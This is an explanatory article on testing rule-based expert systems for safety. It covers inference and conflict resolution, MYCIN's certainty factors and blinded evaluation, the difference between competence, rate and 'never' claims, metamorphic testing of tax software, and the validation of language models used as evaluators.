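# Testing expert systems for safety: coverage and what test results can establish

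## Expert systems and the claims tests are asked to support

An expert system, also called a knowledge-based system, is a program that solves specialist problems by reasoning over explicitly stored knowledge, usually a collection of if-then rules. It keeps this knowledge in a separate store, so that specialists can inspect it and add to it without changing the rest of the program. A payroll program, by contrast, holds its knowledge of tax law implicitly, in the sequence of its instructions. The approach grew out of work at Stanford University in the 1960s and 1970s, and its best-known early product was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on antibiotics for bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the first chapter of a 1984 book by the program's developers, lists what they wanted from an expert system: expert-level solutions, reasoning that people could understand,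 and the flexibility to take in new knowledge easily.

Much of the literature on testing expert systems dates from 1985 to 2000, but hospitals still depend on these systems. *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* (January 2025) reports that most current clinical decision support, the software that guides clinicians on patient care, consists of rule-based expert systems that display alerts. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has a catalogue of thousands of clinical rules, and Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, found only three or four people managing it. Developers also still build new rule-based systems. *Development of a Knowledge Base for an Integrated Older Adult Care Model* describes one that uses if-then rules to match assessments of older people to care plans, and expert panels were reviewing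 its rules as late as March 2025. Outside medicine, *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (2026) states that rules remain central in many safety- and mission-critical settings because engineers can observe a rule-based system's behaviour as it runs and verify its rules formally.

### How rules produce a conclusion

An expert system of this type has two main parts. The rule base holds the if-then rules. The inference engine is a general program that works out which rules apply to the case at hand and carries them out, or "fires" them. Take an invented dosing adviser with three rules:

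1. If the patient's creatinine is high, then kidney function is poor.
2. If kidney function is poor and the kidneys clear the drug, then reduce the dose.
3. If the infection is severe, then keep the full dose.

Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly. Suppose a nurse enters that the creatinine is high and that the kidneys clear the drug. The engine compares these facts with the conditions of the rules. Rule 1 applies, so it fires and adds the fact that kidney function is poor. That fact completes the conditions of rule 2, which fires and recommends a lower dose. This reasoning from data to conclusion is called forward chaining. The chain of dependent rules that leads from the inputs to the conclusion, here rule 1 and then rule 2, is called a path.

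MYCIN mainly used backward chaining, which runs from the goal to the data. The engine starts with the dose and finds the rules that could determine it, rules 2 and 3. Rule 2 needs a value for kidney function, which rule 1 can supply from the creatinine level. No rule supplies the creatinine level, so the program prompts the user for it. The logic is the same in both directions, but the behaviour differs because in backward chaining the rules determine which questions the program asks the user.

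If the infection is also severe, Rules 2 and 3 give opposite advice, and the engine needs a way to choose which to fire, called conflict resolution. CLIPS, a widely used rule language from NASA, keeps the applicable rules in a list, the agenda, and fires the one at the top. The *CLIPS User's Guide* offers seven strategies for ordering the agenda and notes that it is hard to call any one of them clearly better without a particular application in mind. *Conflict Resolution Strategies* explains that the default "depth" strategy places a newly applicable rule above older ones of equal priority.

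Suppose the dosing adviser stops as soon as it has set a dose, and the nurse has already entered the drug. If she then enters the creatinine followed by the infection, rule 3 is the newest on the agenda, so it fires first and sets the full dose. If she enters the infection followed by the creatinine, rule 1 fires first and makes rule 2 applicable. Rule 2 then goes to the top of the agenda, fires, and sets the reduced dose. The advice therefore depends on the order in which she enters the same facts. Under the "breadth" strategy, which puts new rules at the bottom, both orders give the full dose.

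MYCIN weighed competing evidence using certainty factors, numbers from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true) that each rule could carry. *Summary of CF Computations* gives the arithmetic. A rule contributes the certainty of its weakest condition multiplied by the rule's own factor, and two positive contributions X and Y combine as X + Y(1 − X), so 0.5 and 0.6 make 0.8. For contributions of opposite sign, *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a later chapter of the MYCIN book, gives (X + Y) / (1 − min(|X|, |Y|)).

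Suppose rule 1 has a factor of 0.8, rule 2 has a factor of 0.7, and rule 3 counts as evidence against a reduction, with a factor of −0.5. If all the inputs are certain, poor kidney function has a certainty of 0.8, so rule 2 contributes 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 in favour of reducing the dose. Rule 3 contributes −0.5, and the combined certainty is 0.06 / 0.5 = 0.12. Many of MYCIN's conditions were met only if their certainty was above 0.2. Under that convention, any further rule that depended on the reduction would not fire. If the nurse is a little less sure that the infection is severe and enters 0.8 instead of 1, rule 3 contributes −0.4, the combined certainty rises to about 0.27, and the further rule fires.

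### Faults, failures and tests

The vocabulary for judging such behaviour comes from software engineering. Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a report for NASA by a computer scientist at SRI International, distinguishes faults from failures. A fault is a defect in the program, such as a wrong or missing rule. A failure occurs when the program does not behave as its users require. A fault can have no effect for years until some input reaches it. A failure is hazardous if it can contribute to harm. Recommending a full dose for a patient whose kidneys cannot clear the drug is hazardous, while a misspelt word in the program's explanation usually is not.

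The fault can also lie in how the engine combines evidence. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes how, in MYCIN's early years, the engine totalled the evidence for a hypothesis and subtracted the total against it. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring a hypothesis to 0.999, and then a single contrary rule of strength 0.8 would pull it down to 0.199, just under the threshold. This occasionally led the program to wrong conclusions although every rule was as the experts intended. The developers replaced the formula in about 1977, and the new one gives about 0.99 for the same evidence.

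A test case is an input, or a series of inputs, that a tester runs through the system to judge the output. Stachowitz, who worked on validation tools at Lockheed's artificial intelligence centre, defined testing as executing the system on test cases "with the intent of finding errors". The oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct. It may be a known answer, a panel of experts, a mathematical model or a checking program. The input space is the set of all inputs the system could receive, including malformed and implausible ones, such as a creatinine level typed in the wrong units.

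Test results become part of a safety argument, a structured case that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry, taken from its safety standard, ties the case to a given application in a given operating environment, so tests of the dosing adviser on adult wards do not by themselves support its use on children. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues add that the argument has to explain how the available evidence supports the overall claim, and that explanation depends on what the claim is.

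### Three claims and what one test contributes

Testers may want their results to support any of three kinds of claim. A competence claim is that the system can perform well. A rate claim is that it fails no more often than a stated rate, such as once in 10,000 consultations. A "never" claim is that it never does a stated dangerous thing, such as recommending a full dose of a kidney-cleared drug to a patient in kidney failure.

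A single passed test supports the competence claim more than it supports any other. If the dosing adviser handles a hard case as a specialist would, that shows it can handle that case, and a modest set of varied hard cases is a fair demonstration of competence. A single failed test weakens the claim only slightly, because specialists get cases wrong too. Rushby thought early evaluations mainly served this claim. He counted 10 formal test cases for MYCIN and 50 for R1, a system that configured orders for VAX computers, and observed that such tests seemed intended to show that a system could work well rather than to find out how often it worked badly.

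R1's developers tested it on the last ten orders received, corrected the deficiencies that a panel of experts found, and repeated this until they had covered 50 orders and judged R1 ready for routine use. A year later, a human expert was reviewing its configurations and changing 40 to 50 per cent of them. Some of those changes may not have corrected failures, since the human evaluators had disagreed among themselves about the right way to configure a machine. But nobody could have predicted that figure from the 50 orders, many of which were trivial.

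A passed test counts as evidence for a claimed failure rate only if the tester chose the case in a way that represents those the system will meet in use, and even then it is only one sample. Rushby gives the example of a text editor that has a 0.97 probability of running for eight hours without failure when a secretary uses it, but 0.83 when a hacker does, because their inputs differ. A single pass adds very little support, and supporting even a rate of one failure in 1,000 takes thousands of representative cases without a failure. A failed test is stronger evidence. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the chance of seeing any failure in the first 50 cases would be about one in 200, so a failure there should make the tester doubt the claimed rate, though it does not strictly refute it.

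The "never" claim is the most lopsided, because one relevant failure refutes it, while one pass clears only the input tested, unless the tester has a reason to expect other inputs to behave the same way. Repairing the fault does not restore the claim, because the earlier passes came from a different rule base. Unless every possible input is run, tests can support a "never" claim only in combination with something else, such as an analysis of the rules or a separate program that blocks the dangerous output.

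Safety arguments mostly need the rate claim or the "never" claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, count a system as assured when harmful behaviour occurs never or very rarely, with "rarely" quantified. The idea goes back to a workshop in August 1988, where Rushby (1988), in *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems*, argued that for many systems the important question before deployment is "how badly can it fail?" rather than how well it works. He meant mainly safety-critical systems, but also any system where certain failures would be far out of proportion to the benefits of normal operation. He added that even for conventional software, engineers were still debating whether the best techniques for making a system work well were also the best for showing that it cannot go badly wrong.

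Rushby's NASA report, two months later, proposed that developers write down a minimum competency requirement, a precise statement of how badly the system is allowed to perform, separate from any statement of how well it should perform. His example is a program that plans the loading of transport aircraft. It may generally do about as well as an experienced quartermaster, which is hard to specify precisely, but still come with a guarantee that it never puts the aircraft's centre of gravity outside the allowed range. Rushby believed that such guarantees, more than informal evidence of skill, might decide whether anyone would use such software for serious work. That was a judgement about what buyers and regulators ought to accept, not a finding, but it fits the logic of the three claims, because evidence of skill does not establish how badly the system could perform.

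### Why expert systems are hard to test

A tester can recognise a failure only by comparing behaviour with a requirement, but Rushby wrote that most expert systems had no requirements documents. Almost any answer could look reasonable when the program gave it, and a wrong diagnosis, for example, might be discovered only at an autopsy or when a mechanic took the engine apart. He quotes Green and Keyes on the resulting vicious circle, in which nobody required verification of expert systems because nobody knew how to do it, and nobody knew how because nobody had done it. In a report on safety techniques for AI software written after the 1980s, Kroll and Berzins still cite expert systems as a case where specifications are often only implicit.

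Developers also gather the knowledge by trial and error. They interview specialists, write rules, run a few cases, and add a rule whenever they meet a case the existing rules do not handle. Specialists often cannot report accurately how they reach their own decisions, so the interviews leave gaps, and developers fill only the gaps that their cases happen to expose. If they built the rules around certain cases, passing those cases again is almost no evidence that the system handles others correctly. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports the same limitation in current medication alerts, which miss types of error that nobody programmed into the rules.

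Rules that are sound individually can conflict when combined. Rushby gives an example that centres on four rules: P or Q implies A; Q or R implies B; A implies D; B implies not-D. Checking tools of the time compared rules in pairs, and no pair here looks faulty. Yet any case in which Q is true yields both D and not-D. A tester who exercised every rule by setting P alone and then R alone would miss the contradiction. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists conflicting dependencies between alerts, such as shared trigger conditions, among the causes of malfunction in hospitals today. Interactions between rules also make maintenance risky. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* notes that large rule sets are hard to extend without unintentionally disturbing existing behaviour.

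Testers of conventional programs can choose tests that cover the flow of control written in the code. A rule base has no such explicit flow, because the inference engine assembles the sequence of rules for each case. A path in an expert system therefore has to mean a chain of dependent rules rather than a route through the program text. For the same reason, conflict resolution can make it difficult to predict which rules a test will exercise.

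Finally, very similar inputs can produce very different outputs. The dosing adviser's output changed sharply when the nurse entered the same data in a different order, and again when she changed a certainty from 1.0 to 0.8. Rushby argues that this makes it very risky to extrapolate from test cases, but a test-based safety argument has to extrapolate because tests never cover everything. The degree of instability has to be measured for each system. MYCIN's developers, for example, varied the certainty factors in their rules and found that the exact values made little difference to its results.

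### Advice and control

The harm a failure can do depends on how the output is used. An advisory system, or decision aid, gives its answer to a person who decides what to do. An autonomous system acts on its answer directly, by closing a valve or changing an infusion rate. Introducing a journal issue on the safety of knowledge-based systems, Robertson (1997, *Guest Editorial*) allowed that occasional inaccuracies may be acceptable in systems that support operators rather than replace them. On that view, a higher rate of wrong answers is acceptable in the dosing adviser than in a pump that sets the dose itself, because a physician decides what to do with the adviser's answer.

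A physician who reviews the system's advice may not be a reliable check on it. Rushby repeated what he called folklore, that people seldom use decision aids as aids and instead either rely on them completely, which makes the system effectively autonomous, or ignore them. Hospital data now support at least the claim that people ignore them. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* reports that clinicians in South Korea's large referral hospitals overrode 73 per cent of the alerts from the national drug review system, and that studies elsewhere found rates from 62 to 95 per cent. Many of those alerts had little clinical value, so overriding them was often reasonable, but a clinician who dismisses most alerts may well dismiss an important one. And when a missing rule means that no alert appears, the clinician gets no warning to consider. A safety argument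 that relies on human review therefore needs evidence about how people behave when using the system, which tests of the rule base alone cannot supply.

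## Defining failure and judging the system's answers

A tester can count failures only after someone has decided what the system must do. Developers of expert systems in the 1980s often left that undecided, partly because they expected the system's abilities to change as they built it. Rushby proposed that they separate the requirements they could state precisely from those they could not, so that they would not use the difficulty of specifying expertise as an excuse to leave the other requirements vague.

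### Three kinds of requirement

Service requirements cover everything that does not depend on expertise, such as the format of inputs and outputs, the speed of processing and the explanations the program must offer. Rushby saw no reason for these to be less rigorous than the requirements for conventional software. Many developers start from an expert system shell, an inference engine with supporting tools and an empty rule base. The shell must then meet some of the service requirements, and Rushby advised developers to look for precise specifications of what it does.

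Competency requirements concern the knowledge itself. Rushby accepted that they may be vague, as in his example of a program that must diagnose a machine "at the level of competence of factory experts". He divided them into desired and minimum requirements. The desired competency requirement describes how well the system should perform, usually by comparison with human specialists. Rushby expected the minimum competency requirement, already described, to have much in common with a safety specification.

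For the dosing adviser, a service requirement might be that the program rejects a creatinine level entered without a unit. The desired competency requirement might be that its doses match those of the hospital's kidney specialists, and the minimum competency requirement might be that it never recommends a full dose of a kidney-cleared drug to a patient in kidney failure. Safety tests have to cover some service requirements as well as the minimum competency requirement, because breaking a service requirement can also be dangerous. For example, a program that reads micromoles per litre as milligrams per decilitre breaks a service requirement, and it can harm a patient as surely as a program with a missing rule.

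Rushby's example, SRI's Automated Air Load Planning System (AALPS), shows why the split is useful. AALPS produced schedules and layouts for loading army divisions, with their tanks and helicopters, onto transport aircraft. The users wanted a plan close to the optimum, but an optimal plan is hard to define, and it is even harder to tell whether a given plan is optimal. A tester would therefore have no firm basis for calling most plans right or wrong.

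The minimum requirement is much more precise. The aircraft's trim, its balance in flight, must stay within limits at every stage, even when crews move heavy equipment around inside the aircraft and drop it by parachute. A separate program can check this by reading the plan, computing the centre of gravity at each stage and comparing it with the limits.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a 40-tonne aircraft carries two 10-tonne vehicles, one 4 metres ahead of its balance point and one 4 metres behind. The centre of gravity is the sum of each weight times its distance from the balance point, divided by the total weight. At take-off the two vehicles cancel out, so the centre of gravity is at the balance point. The crew then roll the rear vehicle to the ramp, 10 metres back, which moves the centre of gravity to (10 × 10 − 10 × 4) / 60, or 1 metre behind the balance point. After the drop it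 is 10 × 4 / 50, or 0.8 metres, ahead. If the limit is 0.9 metres either way, the plan is safe at take-off and after the drop but unsafe while the vehicle is on the ramp. A loading expert glancing at the layout might miss this, but a checking program would find it every time and could examine thousands of plans overnight.

Rushby thought such requirements would be easiest to write for systems that optimise something, because a tester can often check that an answer is valid without knowing the best answer. They are harder to write for diagnosis. "Never miss a treatable infection" is precise enough, but to check it the tester must know which infection the patient had. Engineers can also keep a checker running in service to block bad outputs. But even a good checker covers only the hazards its designers thought of, and it relies on the data it receives. If the recorded weight of a tank is wrong,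 both the planner and the checker will be wrong.

### Experts as the standard

Where no program can check the answer, the tester needs what Rushby calls a gold standard, which he says can be either the objectively correct answer or the answer human experts give when they have the same information as the system. Testers often cannot obtain the correct answer, and it can be an unfair standard if no expert could have worked it out from the available data. Expert opinion is therefore often the better standard for a competence claim. For a safety claim, the tester should use the actual outcome if it later becomes known, because the infection harms the patient even if experts would have made the same mistake as the system.

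Rushby suggests choosing the experts by the profession's accepted way of assessing skill, if it has one. More often, people recognise expertise by testimonials, years of training, seniority or salary. He considers it most important to agree on the standard before building the system and to keep to it afterwards, since otherwise developers can settle on whichever standard their program meets.

In their survey *Expert system verification and validation*, O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993) favour using "third-party" experts from outside the project and, ideally, outside the sponsoring organisation. They reject the convenient option of having the expert who supplied the knowledge approve the system, because that person is likely to overlook the same things when judging the answers as when supplying the rules. They also reject professional examinations as a test, because these check minimal competence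 across a broad field, while most expert systems cover a narrow specialty.

Evaluators who know that an answer came from a computer may expect too little of the system or, as O'Keefe and O'Leary think more likely, demand superhuman performance. They may also mark down answers from a rival expert or a different school of thought. The remedy is blinding, which means mixing the system's answers with human ones and hiding who wrote each. The tester must first put every answer into a common format, which takes time. Experts' time is also scarce, and the evaluators in one early study of MYCIN took a year to return all their booklets.

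Experts also disagree with one another. Rushby argues that if they agree in only 70 per cent of cases, nobody should expect a system to agree with any one of them in 90 per cent. He adds that it may be fairer to compare the system with the people who do the job now. If an expert accepts 75 per cent of the system's answers but a smaller share of ordinary practitioners' answers, the system could be an improvement. Sometimes the expert is wrong. O'Keefe and O'Leary describe a personnel selection system whose "errors" included cases where the earlier human decision-maker had missed or misread something.

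These allowances are reasonable for judging the system's competence, but they can mislead a safety tester. A score of 75 per cent does not show whether the other answers were harmless differences of opinion or lethal mistakes. O'Keefe and O'Leary point out that some 95 to 98 per cent of US firms do not go bankrupt in any year, so a program meant to predict bankruptcies could classify about 95 per cent of firms correctly without finding any that failed. They recommend deciding which confusions are tolerable. For example, it may be acceptable to classify an A as a B but never as a C. The tester should then report the two kinds of error separately.

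They also distinguish the builder's risk of rejecting a valid system from the user's risk of accepting an invalid one. A high user's risk was tolerable for R1, a program that configured computer orders, because the people who had done the job before were also unreliable. They write that testers of medical systems must show that the user's risk is virtually zero, and acknowledge that this is very difficult.

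### The blinded evaluation of MYCIN

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, followed most of these precautions. Their earlier evaluation, on blood infections, had gone well but was hard to interpret because it was not blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. The new study was on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The task was to choose drugs before the laboratory had identified the organism.

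A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its rules on meningitis chose ten hard-to-diagnose patients from the records of a county hospital. The selection had to include one to three viral cases and at least one bacterial, one fungal and one tuberculous case. The researchers ran MYCIN, unmodified, on a written summary of each case. They gave the same summaries to five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student, who could consult any books and take as long as they liked. The treatment each patient had actually received served as the ninth human prescription.

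The evaluators were eight specialists from other institutions who had all published on meningitis. For each case, they wrote their own recommendation and then rated the ten prescriptions, which they received in random order and a standard format. They did not know that one of the prescribers was a program. They could rate a prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Yu and colleagues counted the first two ratings as acceptable.

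| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases with a treatable organism left uncovered (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
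| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

This is good evidence of MYCIN's competence, because it matched specialists on hard and varied cases and the evaluators could not have favoured or penalised it for being a computer. The comparison was also demanding, since three of the five faculty members would have qualified as evaluators. MYCIN's lead over the best human, 65 against 62.5 per cent, is a difference of two ratings in 80, which is too small to mean much. Yu and colleagues' statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the evaluators rated all ten prescribers equally, but it does not show that MYCIN was better than the best specialist.

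The study is much weaker evidence of safety, partly because the ratings do not measure danger. For one patient with meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin. Four evaluators had chosen the same drug. The other four had added chloramphenicol until the laboratory identified the organism, and they rated MYCIN's choice not acceptable. Nobody can tell from the 35 per cent of unfavourable ratings how many of MYCIN's prescriptions would have harmed a patient.

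The last column comes closer to a minimum competency requirement, because it compares each prescription with the organism that the laboratory eventually found. MYCIN covered the organism every time, but a program that missed a treatable organism in one case in ten on average would still have about a 35 per cent chance of missing none in ten cases. Physicians can also avoid misses by overprescribing. The doctors who treated these patients never missed an organism either, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. A safety requirement for MYCIN would therefore have needed to limit unnecessary drugs as well as missed organisms.

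Yu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, because consecutive admissions might have produced a narrow range of illnesses and a weak test of skill. That was sensible for their purpose, but the results cannot be used to estimate how often MYCIN would fail on the patients a hospital normally sees. The program also worked from carefully prepared summaries, so the study provides little evidence about what would happen if a tired doctor entered a wrong value or left one out. The researchers named the small number of cases as their main limitation and explained that each evaluator already had 100 prescriptions to rate. They also reported tests on several hundred other cases, which they took to confirm the program's competence. They wrote that the data "demonstrate the program's reliability", but ten cases are too few to show this if reliability means a low rate of failure.

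### Cheaper ways to judge an answer

Panels like this are too expensive for the thousands of tests that a safety claim needs. Rushby pointed out that the task is easier if the tester looks only for implausible or suspicious answers instead of grading fairly good ones. Several methods remove the expert from most of the tests, though each misses certain kinds of failure.

One method, which Rushby calls a model-based adversary, works when engineers have an accurate model of the equipment. Diagnosing a fault in an electrical circuit is hard because many faults might explain the symptoms, but calculating the symptoms of a known fault is straightforward. The tester puts a fault into the model, calculates the symptoms, gives them to the expert system and compares its diagnosis with the fault. The tester knows the correct answer because they chose the fault. A circuit of 100 components that can each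 fail in one way has 100 single faults and 4,950 pairs, and a computer could test them all. If two faults produce identical symptoms, the tester should accept either diagnosis.

If the simulation's model leaves out a fault, such as a loose connector, the tests will never include it, and the expert system's rules may omit it too if the same engineers supplied both. O'Keefe and O'Leary warn that because simulations are imperfect, a system that performs well in one may perform worse with the real equipment. They still consider simulation especially valuable for real-time control systems, because nobody would let an unproven program control the real equipment.

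Rushby also suggests screening answers with a linear model, which multiplies each piece of evidence by a weight and adds the results. Such models can be surprisingly good at judgement tasks. Rushby cites an experiment by Dawes and Corrigan on predicting students' grades at the University of Oregon. The experts' predictions had a correlation of 0.37 with the actual grades. Linear models fitted to imitate those experts reached 0.43, a model that gave every item the same weight reached 0.60, and a model fitted to the grades themselves reached 0.69. Linear models do well when increasing any one factor always shifts the outcome in the same direction, whatever the other factors are, and when the measurements are noisy.

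The tester runs each case through both the expert system and the linear model. If their answers differ, the case goes to a human expert. If they agree, the tester accepts the answer or sends only a random sample of such cases for review. Experts therefore spend most of their time on the cases most likely to be informative. The linear model also serves as a baseline, since there is little point in using a complex rule base that cannot outperform it.

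However, the screen is weakest on exceptions, where it matters most for safety. Developers write many rules to handle exceptions, such as a drug that is normally safe but dangerous in combination with another. If one of these rules is missing, the expert system and the linear model both give the ordinary answer, so the screen accepts the case. Random review offers limited protection. Suppose the two agree on 9,000 cases and five of those answers are dangerous. If experts review 200 of the cases at random, the chance that they see any of the five is about 11 per cent.

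Testers can also compare two versions of a program through differential testing. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, describes this as running two programs that should agree and treating any disagreement as a possible bug. The technique is currently used when replacing old business software. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026) describes running each test on the original COBOL program and its new Java translation, then comparing which parts of the program ran, which external operations they used and in what order, and the variables' final values. This checks that the new program is compatible with the old one, but not that either is correct. If the old rule base recommended a dangerous dose, a faithful translation will do the same.

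Comparing independently written versions of a system helps only to the extent that they contain different mistakes. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026) notes that comparing several programs assumes that incorrect ones will differ from each other, which may not be true. One reason to doubt this for expert systems is that two teams that interview the same specialists or read the same guideline are likely to leave out the same things.

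Agreement also covers only the cases tested. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had language models translate US tax forms into programs. They compared each program, line by line of the form, with reference returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax package, and had the model rewrite any function that disagreed. They then tested the finished programs on separate returns written by accountants. The programs from GPT-6 got all of these right, while those from Claude Fable 5.1 got 72.5 per cent right. Both models used the same reference returns, so repairing a program against them was not enough by itself to make it correct on other returns. Han and colleagues state that agreement on a finite set of returns does not establish that a program matches the rules for every taxpayer.

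### Checking relations between answers

In metamorphic testing, the tester runs the system on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. This requires neither a known correct answer nor a second program. A tester who does not know the sine of some angle x can still check that the program gives the same value for x and for x + 2π. For the dosing adviser, one such relation is that entering the same facts in a different order must not change the dose. Checking this requires no physician and would have exposed the failure that the "depth" strategy caused in the earlier example.

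Researchers have used the method on search engines, machine-learning classifiers and autonomous vehicles, but its later use on tax software is more relevant to expert systems. Although tax software usually holds its rules in ordinary code instead of a separate rule base, the testing problem is much the same because there are many rules, they interact and change every year, and working out the right answer for a new case takes a specialist. For *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022), Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues worked with tax experts to derive 16 relations from the tax authority's publications. The relations cover age and blindness, three kinds of tax credit, and itemised deductions.

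A typical relation compares two taxpayers who are identical except that one is blind. The program must compute at least as large a refund for the blind taxpayer, counting tax owed as a negative refund, because blind people receive a larger deduction. Other relations require equal refunds. In 2020, a married couple filing jointly with an income above $56,844 could not receive the earned income credit, so claiming it should not have changed their refund. Two relations compare four taxpayers at once. One of these requires that an education credit benefit people below an income threshold at least as much as people above it, where the credit shrinks.

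Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues built a tool that generates a random taxpayer, changes the relevant entries to create a second taxpayer, and runs both through OpenTaxSolver. If the two results depart from the relation by more than a small tolerance, the tool records a failure and concentrates its search near the largest departures. They tested the versions of OpenTaxSolver for tax years 2018 to 2021, allowing 15 minutes for each relation and averaging over ten runs. They found no failures in the 2018 and 2019 versions. The 2020 version violated seven of the 16 relations and the 2021 version violated six. The table gives a selection.

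| Relation | Failures, 2019 version | Failures, 2020 version | Failures, 2021 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being blind or 65 and over never lowers the refund | 0 of 35,970 | 0 of 36,255 | 0 of 32,456 |
| Married people filing separately gain nothing by claiming the earned income credit (in 2021 they could) | 0 of 36,660 | 16,381 of 19,936 | 0 of 32,343 |
| Joint filers above the income limit gain nothing by claiming it | 0 of 37,170 | 18,258 of 18,258 | 16,556 of 16,556 |
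| For joint filers under the income limit, a larger education credit never lowers the refund | 0 of 18,450 | 33 of 18,096 | 33 of 16,492 |
| Medical expenses below 7.5 per cent of income change nothing | 0 of 36,210 | 15 of 36,160 | 5,508 of 27,348 |

The test for joint filers failed on every pair, and the tool found the first failure in about 0.04 seconds. The program was not checking the income limit. In 2021 the law changed to make people filing separately eligible, so the failure for that group disappeared although nobody had repaired the program. Some of the rare failures came from rounding when a refund was close to zero. To trace the others, the researchers trained decision trees, a simple type of branching classifier, to separate failing cases from passing ones. For medical expenses, the tree linked the failures to taxpayers who chose to itemise their deductions and claimed more than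 $13,487. The researchers suspected that the cause was a recent update that had let users choose between itemised and standard deductions.

These counts are not failure rates for real taxpayers, because the tool generates its own cases and favours those likely to fail. One missing condition can also produce thousands of failures. When a relation passed 90 times in a row from one starting case, the researchers used a statistical rule to accept that at least 95 per cent of the variations on that case would pass. This is modest support for a safety claim, because up to one variation in 20 could still fail and the result applies only to variations on that case.

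A more basic weakness is that an incorrect program can satisfy the relations. The relation for blindness holds even if the program gives blind taxpayers a one-dollar deduction instead of the proper one. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that charges a flat 12 per cent. On an income of $20,000 it computes a tax of $2,400, but the correct figure is $2,168, with 10 per cent charged on the first $11,600 and 12 per cent on the rest. The program still satisfies the obvious relation that people with higher incomes pay more. Similarly, a dosing adviser that gives everyone a full dose satisfies the relation that worse kidney function must never raise the dose.

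Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues respond with relations between rates of change, which they call higher-order relations. For example, if the tax rate rises from 12 to 22 per cent at an income of $40,525, tax should rise by 12 cents per extra dollar between $35,000 and $40,525, and by an average of about 18 cents between $35,000 and $48,000. The test checks only whether the second figure is larger, so a flat-rate program fails, but a program that charged 20 per cent instead of 22 would still pass. Each sharper relation excludes more wrong programs, but the tester cannot tell from the relations alone how many remain.

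Finding the relations also takes work. *On the Potential and Limitations of Few-Shot In-Context Learning* (2023) calls extracting them from tax publications tedious and time-consuming, and explores using language models to translate the text into logical formulas. *Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* (2024) says pension and annuity forms need more relations and suggests that the taxpayer's age and the annuity's starting date could yield 20.

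Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues automated more of the work. They assigned language models the roles of tax expert, programmer and tester, and had the tester generate metamorphic cases and send any violations back for repair. For the hardest of their six tasks, which concerned pension distributions, they generated code ten times and recorded the share of reference tests that the worst attempt passed. With GPT-4o in every role, that share was 72 per cent without metamorphic testing, 83 per cent with ordinary relations and 88 per cent with higher-order ones. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 45, 55 and 69 per cent. These models are now old, so the gains are better evidence about the method than about what current models can do. Higher-order testing roughly quadrupled the amount of text the models processed. The researchers acknowledge that their three categories of relation do not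 cover all tax behaviour and that their handwritten reference program may contain bugs.

### Language models as judges

A language model can also act as the evaluator. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes having a model score another system's output against criteria such as accuracy, completeness and safety. A model can rate in an afternoon what took MYCIN's evaluators months. But the model is then part of the test, and *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) argues that it needs to be validated too.

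Models have had uneven results as judges so far. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared them with physicians on five clinical tasks. On three, the best model agreed with the physicians as well as the physicians agreed with one another. On emergency care cases, Claude reached 91 per cent agreement, compared with 88 per cent among physicians. No single unmodified model matched the physicians' agreement on all five tasks. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini reached 68 per cent, while Claude and GPT-5 reached only 28 to 30 per cent when scoring the same answers against the same rubric. A tester who chose Claude because of its results on the emergency cases would therefore have had a poor judge for these diagnostic cases.

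Agreement also varies with the quality being judged. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that Williams and colleagues compared five model judges with clinicians and found that even the best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Combining the judges into a jury helped little. *AI Consilium* concludes that testers should validate a judge separately for each criterion, because a model that recognises a complete answer may not recognise an unsafe one.

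Studies disagree on whether model judges err towards leniency or strictness when rating safety. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested questions that lacked necessary information, where a safe answer should express uncertainty. On a sample of 50 items, the model judges were more lenient than the clinicians. The size of that gap is uncertain because the two independent clinicians agreed only moderately with each other, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a jury of models was stricter, scoring clinical safety almost one point lower on average than licensed clinicians did. The jury and clinicians also agreed less on safety than on any other quality, and their safety scores were within one point of each other 79 per cent of the time.

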